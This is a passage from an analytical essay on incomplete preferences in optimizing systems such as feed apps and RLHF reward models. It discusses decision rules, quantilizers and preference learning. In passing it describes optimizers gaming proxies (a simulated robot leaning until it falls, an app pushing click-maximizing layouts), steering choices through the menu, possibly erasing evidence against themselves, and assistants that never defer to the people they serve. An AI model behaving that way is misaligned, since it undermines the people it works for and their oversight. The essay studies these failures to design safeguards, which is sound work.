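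Learning is a less convincing explanation for another result. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a chatbot's internal activity to make it seek or avoid a personal relationship with users. About 2,000 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. People rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet those versions increased people's inclination to seek AI companionship in future by 5.83 points, and had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health.

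People who had discovered that a product was good for them would probably not show this pattern. But the difference is modest, and it concerns intentions rather than the choices that P* requires. It also appeared only after repeated use. In a separate study, Kirk and colleagues found no effect on these intentions a month after a single conversation.

Influence can also outlast the system that caused it. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid almost 5,000 American users of X to use either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 11.7% of those moved to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. Those who moved also became somewhat more conservative in their opinions on policy and current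 events, though their party loyalties didn't change. Moving people off the algorithm had no comparable effect in the other direction.

The likely reason is that people keep following accounts the algorithm introduced to them, so their chronological feed still reflects its earlier suggestions. Gauthier and colleagues caution that people had picked their original feeds themselves, so the two groups may also have differed in ways that affected how they responded. But an analyst who turns off an app's optimizer and records what people choose next can't assume the optimizer no longer influences those choices.

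These experiments suggest that ordinary use can produce contrary choices that would erase evidence against an optimizer. None of them tested whether an optimizer learns to erase that evidence.

### Protecting the evidence

The simplest safeguard is to fix the evidence before deployment. If P* ranked A above S on the day the app launched, moving someone from A to S remains a violation whatever they choose later. The app then gains nothing by inducing contrary choices. However, this also prevents people from correcting their early views. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may go on encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

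Updating the evidence periodically may not help. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep him one, and he will express the same preferences at the next update. Fixed evidence also doesn't cover layouts that the developers invent after launch.

An analyst could instead keep collecting choices and discard those that the app has influenced. This requires a way to identify influence, and after someone has used an app for a year, it has some influence on nearly every choice they make. Discarding all of those choices would have the same effect as fixing the evidence at launch. A narrower rule would discard a choice only if the app had misled the person or hidden an option. The analyst could then count choices people made after learning from the app and changing their minds, but would also count those made after the app had slowly changed their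 tastes while telling them nothing false.

The remaining safeguard is to use the choices people would have made without the system. Carroll and colleagues' natural-shifts objective works this way, and Armstrong and colleagues propose a "counterfactual" method that makes any learning process uninfluenceable. People's views can then develop, but only as they would have without the system. If someone took up an AI tutor to broaden their taste in music, the method would evaluate the tutor by the taste they were trying to leave behind. It can therefore also lock in early views that would have lasted without the system.

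No one can observe what a particular person would have chosen without the optimizer, but developers can estimate how people choose on average without it by randomly withholding it from some new users and asking everyone the same questions equally often. Suppose that, among people who previously always chose A over S, 20 out of 1,000 without the optimizer choose S at least once, compared with 150 out of 1,000 with it. The optimizer then accounts for about 130 of the 150. The comparison has to start with new users because people who have already used the optimizer may still be influenced by it, as the users of X seem to have been.

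Since each safeguard can exclude legitimate changes of mind, an analyst should calculate P* twice, once from the choices made before launch and once from all welfare-relevant choices. The analyst should then explain any ranking that appears only in the first. If people chose S over A because they had learned something true about it, the older ranking is probably out of date. If they chose S because the app had hidden A, the analyst should discard those choices and report the move from A to S as a violation. If the app changed their tastes without misleading them, the analyst should report both results, since the move is a violation under the earlier choices, but A and S are unranked when the later ones are included.

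## Deciding what an optimizer may do among unranked options

However well an analyst protects the evidence, P* will leave some layouts unranked, and the app still has to show the person something. The developers need a rule for choosing, and the main candidates are these:

- Undominated choice allows any option to which no available option is better.
- The baseline rule keeps the baseline unless some available option is better.
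- Maximin finds each option's lowest admissible utility and picks the option whose lowest is highest.
- Minimax regret finds how far each option falls short of the best available one in each frame, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.
- A weighted sum gives each frame a fixed weight and picks the option with the highest total.
- A quantilizer picks at random from the options that score well on the proxy, instead of always taking the top one.
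- Asking returns the choice to the person.

The table applies them to the news-feed example. The baseline S has a utility of 5 in both frames, A has 6 in both, and B has 9 when the person is calm and 2 when they are hurried. The weighted sum weights the two frames equally.

| Rule | From S, A and B | From S and B | What it compares across frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undominated choice | A or B | S or B | nothing |
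| Baseline rule | A | S | nothing |
| Maximin | A | S | levels of utility |
| Minimax regret | A | B | differences in utility |
| Weighted sum | A | B | differences in utility |
| Quantilizer | A or B, at random | S or B, at random | nothing |
| Asking | B if calm, A if hurried | B if calm, S if hurried | nothing |

Minimax regret picks the option whose largest shortfall from the best available utility is smallest. The best available utilities are 9 when calm and 6 when hurried. S falls short of these by 4 and 1, A by 3 and 0, and B by 0 and 4, so the rule picks A. Without A, the best hurried utility drops to 5. The largest shortfall is then 4 for S and 3 for B, so the rule picks B.

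Four of the rules select A when it is available but differ when it isn't. The choice of rule therefore matters most when the optimizer can't find an unambiguous improvement.

### Rules that use only the ranking

Undominated choice follows Sen's view that reasoning can properly end with an option that isn't best. It never contradicts the person's consistent choices, and it needs no information beyond P*. Its main drawback is that the final choice requires another criterion. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) cites research suggesting that people often choose in two stages, first narrowing the menu to undominated options and then using a secondary criterion, sometimes with some randomness. If an app narrows the menu this way but then chooses by clicks, it will always show B.

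A stricter version allows only options that are best under at least one admissible utility function. This can rule out compromises. Suppose the app offers S, B and a third layout, V, which has a calm utility of 1 and a hurried utility of 7. All three are undominated, but B is best when the person is calm and V is best when they are hurried. The stricter version therefore excludes S, the only layout reasonably good in both frames.

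The baseline rule is more cautious. It resembles the economist Truman Bewley's inertia assumption, that people who can't put precise probabilities on events keep their current plan unless an alternative is better under every probability they consider reasonable. Carroll and colleagues' test of unambiguous desirability applies nearly the same idea to AI systems. The baseline rule is attractive because the person is no worse off than if the optimizer had done nothing, whichever frame turns out to matter.

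The rule gives a lot of power to whoever sets the baseline. If the app launches with B instead of S, nothing is better than B, so the app keeps B and its 30 clicks even though A is available. Developers who expect to follow this rule have a reason to launch with the layout that suits them. An analyst can reduce the problem by using a baseline that the developers didn't pick for this purpose, such as a plain chronological feed or the last layout the person chose.

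The rule needs a second condition, because an option that improves on the baseline can still be worse than another available option, as layout E was in the earlier tests. The developers should therefore choose an undominated option from those that improve on the baseline.

Even then, an optimizer can use up most of an improvement to raise its proxy. If the app shows B on a share p of days and A on the rest, the person's expected hurried utility is 6 − 4p, which stays above S's 5 as long as p is below 1/4. An optimizer that maximizes clicks will push p almost to this limit. Clicks then average about 16.5 instead of A's 12, and the person loses nearly all of the hurried gain from switching from S to A. The baseline rule allows this mixture because it is still better than S in both frames, and it is undominated because it beats A when the person is calm.

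### Rules that compare the frames

Maximin, minimax regret and weighted sums never pick a dominated option. If x has higher utility than y in every frame, x also has a higher minimum, smaller regrets and a higher weighted total (as long as no weight is negative and at least one is positive). These rules usually narrow the choice further than P* does, but only by using comparisons between frames, which don't come from the person's choices.

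Maximin compares utility levels, so it rejects B because 2 is lower than 5. This assumes that a hurried utility of 2 is worse than a calm utility of 5. Adding 10 to every hurried utility does not change how the person chooses, but the lowest utilities are then 5 for S, 6 for A and 9 for B, so maximin picks B.

That change doesn't affect minimax regret, which uses only differences within a frame. But the rule must still compare calm shortfalls with hurried ones. If we double the hurried utilities, B's shortfall against S rises from 3 to 6 while S's shortfall against B stays at 4, so the rule switches from B to S.

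Minimax regret can also switch its choice because of a layout it doesn't choose. With S, B and V available, their largest shortfalls are 4, 5 and 8 respectively, so minimax regret chooses S. If the developers remove V, it chooses B. An optimizer that controls which layouts are available could therefore steer the choice by adding or removing layouts that won't be chosen.

A weighted sum doesn't have this weakness, because each layout's total doesn't depend on the other layouts on the menu. B beats S when the weight on calm utility is above 3/7, and beats A when it is above 4/7. Both thresholds depend on the units of the two scales, so "both frames count equally" has no definite meaning until someone fixes the units.

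One way to fix them is to set the worst available layout to 0 and the best to 1 in each frame. But when only S and B are available, each layout gets 1 in one frame and 0 in the other, so equal weights produce a tie. This happens with any two options that the frames rank in opposite orders, even if the options differ enormously in one frame and trivially in the other, because the method treats both differences as the same size.

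Money is another possible common scale. In *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, Burone and Decancq (2026) measure how well someone's life is going by equivalent income, the income that, combined with perfect health and social relations, the person would consider as good as their actual life. If the person can't rank some of these alternatives against their own life, the result is an interval instead of a single figure.

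To rank everyone, an analyst has to turn each interval into one number. Burone and Decancq prove that any measure satisfying four conditions takes the form

(1 − α) × lower limit + α × upper limit,

with α between 0 and 1. One of the conditions already requires a constant trade-off between the two limits, so the theorem is less surprising than it sounds. But nothing in the other conditions helps to choose α. The choice of perfect health and social relations as the reference point is also a value judgment, as they acknowledge.

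Their survey of 2,050 Dutch adults shows how much α can matter. About 26% of respondents said at some point that they couldn't rank their own life against an alternative. When Burone and Decancq took the cautious approach of using only the lower limits, two thirds of the people in the bottom tenth had answered "Don't know". These people were there mainly because their intervals were wide. They had higher incomes than the people who replaced them when α was higher. Only 42% of that bottom tenth stayed there under the upper limits.

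Maximin has a similar bias. If a company used each user's lowest utility to decide whose feed to improve first, it would tend to pick users whose calm and hurried choices conflicted most. It could choose a user whose feed was excellent in the calm frame and slightly worse than poor in the hurried one over a user whose feed was poor in both.

### Limiting how hard the proxy is optimized

The developers may not know the utilities at all. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is designed for cases where an optimizer's goal leaves out things people care about. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from Taylor's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes it as a compromise between imitating a person and maximizing a score.

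A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each option under some ordinary way of choosing, such as human designers deciding which layout to release. A q-quantilizer takes the options with the highest proxy scores that together make up a share q of the base probability, then picks one at random in proportion to that probability. With q = 1 it chooses as the designers would, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer that considers only layouts the designers might have released.

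The formal guarantee covers every cost function c that is never negative:

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution.

This holds because a q-quantilizer picks each option at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. Expected cost is the sum of each option's cost times its probability, so it also grows by at most a factor of 1/q. The expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most ten times that of the designers.

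No method with the same guarantee gets a higher expected proxy score. If a method picked some option more than 1/q times as often as the designers do, its expected harm would exceed the limit in the case where only that option was harmful. Every method with the guarantee must therefore keep each option's probability within this cap, and the expected proxy score is highest when the highest-scoring options get as much probability as the cap allows.

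In the feed example, suppose the designers would release S with probability 75%, A with 20% and B with 5%. The top 10% by clicks consists of B's 5% and another 5% from A, so a 0.1-quantilizer shows A and B half the time each. If we define loss as any fall in hurried utility below S, the designers' expected loss is 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 and the quantilizer's is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, exactly ten times as much.

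We can measure harm separately in each frame this way, and the guarantee will hold for all frames at once. The frames don't need a common scale, because changing the units of a utility function multiplies both sides of the inequality by the same number. Quantilizers therefore suit an incomplete criterion well, though the guarantee is only useful if the designers rarely do much harm in any frame.

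Quantilizers don't respect P*, however. If the designers would also release D with probability 5%, and S with a probability 5 percentage points lower, the top 10% by clicks consists of B and D. The quantilizer then shows D half the time, although A is available and better in both frames. The developers can prevent this by removing dominated options before applying the rule.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines the guarantee's assumptions. It treats what the designer wants as the proxy plus a hidden remainder, and assumes that the average remainder under the base distribution isn't too negative. The best strategy then depends on what the proxy can miss.

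| What the proxy can miss | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Unlimited harms but only limited benefits | a quantilizer |
| Unlimited benefits but only limited harms | either copying or maximizing |
| Unlimited harms and benefits | copying |

Large hidden benefits can mask large hidden harms in the average. The designers might release some terrible layouts and some wonderful ones that balance out, and selecting by clicks could then keep the terrible ones and discard the wonderful ones.

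Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to travel forward without falling, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers beat ordinary reinforcement learners on all three tasks, but the more relevant comparison is with copying the demonstrations. A 0.01-quantilizer clearly beat copying on the robot task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two, one of which was the only task where the guarantee held in theory. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines, which fits the comparison with reinforcement learning better than the comparison with copying.

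MIRI also warns that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The guarantee for a single choice doesn't carry over to a sequence when the harm comes from a combination of choices. If an app uses a 0.5-quantilizer for each of 20 layout changes, a particular harmful sequence can become 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely as it would be if the designers chose the changes. To keep the original guarantee, the app would have to apply the quantilizer once, to whole sequences of changes.

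### Returning the choice to the person

Asking the person seems the most respectful rule, and it works well when they know something the optimizer doesn't. Benavoli and colleagues study when an AI assistant has a reason to ask. The assistant can make a change, do nothing, or defer to the person, who either allows the change or stops it. Its goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, which it has to learn from their past choices.

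Suppose the assistant thinks a change is equally likely to make the person 2 points better off or 1 point worse off. Making the change is worth 0.5 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the person never makes mistakes, deferring to them is worth 1 on average, because they allow the change only when it helps. If they decide wrongly a fraction e of the time, deferring is worth 1 − 1.5e, which is better than making the change outright only if e is below 1/3.

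An assistant that is certain of the answer gains nothing by deferring, and it expects a worse result if the person makes mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues therefore conclude that an assistant will defer to a fallible person only if it represents its own uncertainty. They simulated 1,000 problems in which an assistant learned from 30 noisy comparisons. An assistant that used a single best estimate of the person's utilities never deferred.

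Deferring also takes the person's time. If messages have any downside, an assistant that is certain won't defer even to someone who never makes mistakes. An app with many unranked layouts can save time by asking only about the undominated ones.

The answer may still depend on when the app asks, as it does in the table. Some people also won't have an answer. Burone and Decancq found that respondents who answered "Don't know" typically did so early in the questioning and took longer to respond. This suggests they found the comparison hard and weren't just inattentive.

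### Matching the rule to the gap

The best rule depends partly on why P* doesn't rank the options. If nobody has faced them, or the analyst discarded the relevant choices, the developers should collect better evidence by asking people or running a trial. The baseline rule is a sensible stopgap. Undominated choice is a poor one, because a layout that nobody has tested counts as undominated by default.

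Maximin and minimax regret are much easier to justify when the gap comes from an unknown fact, because the person has one utility function. The admissible functions differ only in the probabilities they use, so they all share a scale. In the earlier example, layout H has an expected utility of 7 − 5p, where p is the chance that it disturbs the person's sleep, and S has a utility of 5. If a sleep study puts p between 0.2 and 0.5, H's expected utility is between 4.5 and 6. Maximin keeps S because H could be as low as 4.5. Minimax regret picks H because H could fall short of S by at most 0.5, while S could fall short of H by 1. The developers still have to decide how cautious to be, but they don't have to invent an exchange rate between frames.

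If calm and hurried choices conflict, developers do need such an exchange rate to use maximin, minimax regret or a weighted sum. The weights need a source of authority. A person could choose their own, though that choice is also made in some frame. A regulator or a published company policy could also set them. If developers set the weights themselves, they should at least do so before they know which layouts will benefit. A team that sees the click counts first may find reasons to give calm utility a weight above 4/7. Without an accepted source for the weights, it is safer to keep a baseline that the developers didn't choose or to let the person switch between layouts.

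Asking the person may achieve little when the options are on a par, because they can know everything relevant and still have no preference. Undominated choice is reasonable here, and tossing a coin keeps the proxy from determining every such choice. The developers can usually skip asking unless the person cares about making the choice.

### How AI training handles unranked pairs

Developers commonly train language models on people's comparisons of two answers. A person picks the better answer, a reward model learns to predict these picks, and further training raises the language model's predicted reward. Benavoli and colleagues call this procedure "flawed from the start", arguing that it usually forces people to pick one answer even when they can't compare the two.

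Their argument starts with a person who has two utility functions and, when forced to choose, combines them using a weight that varies from one occasion to the next. In the feed example, suppose the weight on calm utility averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The person prefers B to S whenever the weight is above 3/7, which happens about 76% of the time if the weights are roughly normal. The person always prefers A to S, because A is better at every weight.

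When a person is forced to choose between two options they find hard to compare, a learner that assumes a single utility function will treat the 24% of choices that go to S as mistakes. The person then looks less competent than they are, so an assistant seems to have less reason to defer to them. An assistant that is certain of the person's utilities won't defer at all.

Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that two options are incomparable and having the assistant learn several utility functions instead of one. They prove that, if the person makes no mistakes, deferring is never worse than the alternatives under all of these functions. They also expect such an assistant to defer more often, because several functions are harder to estimate than one.

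This result is limited, because an option that is "never worse under all of them" isn't necessarily better. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, the person keeps the existing option unless the new one dominates it. If the assistant proposes replacing S with B, deferring leaves the person with S, while acting immediately gives them B. P* ranks neither outcome above the other, so the assistant's preferences give it no reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues say that the assistant takes no action in such cases. That is sensible, but it requires adding the baseline rule to the incomplete preference, because incompleteness alone doesn't imply it.

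*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) works out how a system could learn from such reports. A person compares two runs of the system and says which is better, or that they are equally good or incomparable. Drago and colleagues point out that developers often discard comparisons the person can't decide, although these show where the person's objectives conflict.

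Their model gives each answer a score, and the probability of an answer is proportional to e raised to its score. With two objectives, let d₁ and d₂ be the first run's advantage on each. The scores are:

- first is better: (d₁ + d₂)/2
- second is better: −(d₁ + d₂)/2
- equally good: a constant α
- incomparable: γ|d₁ − d₂|/√2 + β

The last score rises when the objectives disagree, and γ controls how quickly. For example, let α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, with the calm and hurried utilities as the objectives. For B compared with S, the advantages are 4 and −3, and the model predicts "incomparable" 75% of the time. For A compared with S, both advantages are 1, and the model predicts "incomparable" 17% of the time and "A is better", the most likely answer, 47% of the time.

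Drago and colleagues prove that learning this way is harder than learning from ordinary preferences. No model with sensible predictions for all four answers gives a convex training problem, so training can settle on a solution that isn't the best one. Their upper bound on the resulting error includes a term that grows with the share of "incomparable" answers and doesn't shrink with more data. With two objectives, they can avoid this by solving a finite number of easier problems, but they don't have an efficient method for three.

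A learner can also infer less from the answers as the number of objectives grows. With two, it can recover both utilities, but not which is which or how strongly they conflict. In the feed example, it wouldn't know which function was calm utility unless someone had recorded the frame. With three or more, infinitely many sets of utilities can fit the same answers. Drago and colleagues demonstrate the method only in a small grid world, and they assume that every "incomparable" answer reflects conflicting objectives. A confused person might also answer "incomparable", so developers would still need to find out why people chose it.

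### Does acting complete the ranking?

The obvious objection to both proposals is that a system has to act. An app can't show two unranked layouts in the same place at the same time, and showing one in effect ranks it higher. On this view, allowing "incomparable" as an answer only delays a decision that forced choice would require immediately.

Drago and colleagues' method gives this reply some support. It learns several utility functions and then finds policies by maximizing weighted sums of them, so someone has to choose the weights before the system can act. The model also assumes an exchange rate between the objectives. Its scores for "better" depend on the sum d₁ + d₂, so one point on either objective counts the same. If developers use equal weights because the theory guarantees that the learner recovers the equal-weight optimum, they are relying on this assumption about how people answer.

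But an optimizer can choose without following a complete ranking. The baseline rule keeps whichever of S and B is the baseline, which no single ranking of the two layouts could produce. Minimax regret picks B when only S and B are available, but picks S when V is added. Among the rules that use utilities, only maximin and weighted sums produce choices that match a fixed ranking of the layouts.

The reply is right that every rule leads to some outcome, and that the person may object to it. Recording incomparability still lets the developers choose the rule separately and change it later. If the reward model learned only that someone picked B over S 76% of the time, the developers couldn't tell from that figure whether the person slightly preferred B and often made mistakes, or couldn't rank the two. The app could reasonably show B in the first case, but in the second it might do better to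 keep S or let the person choose.
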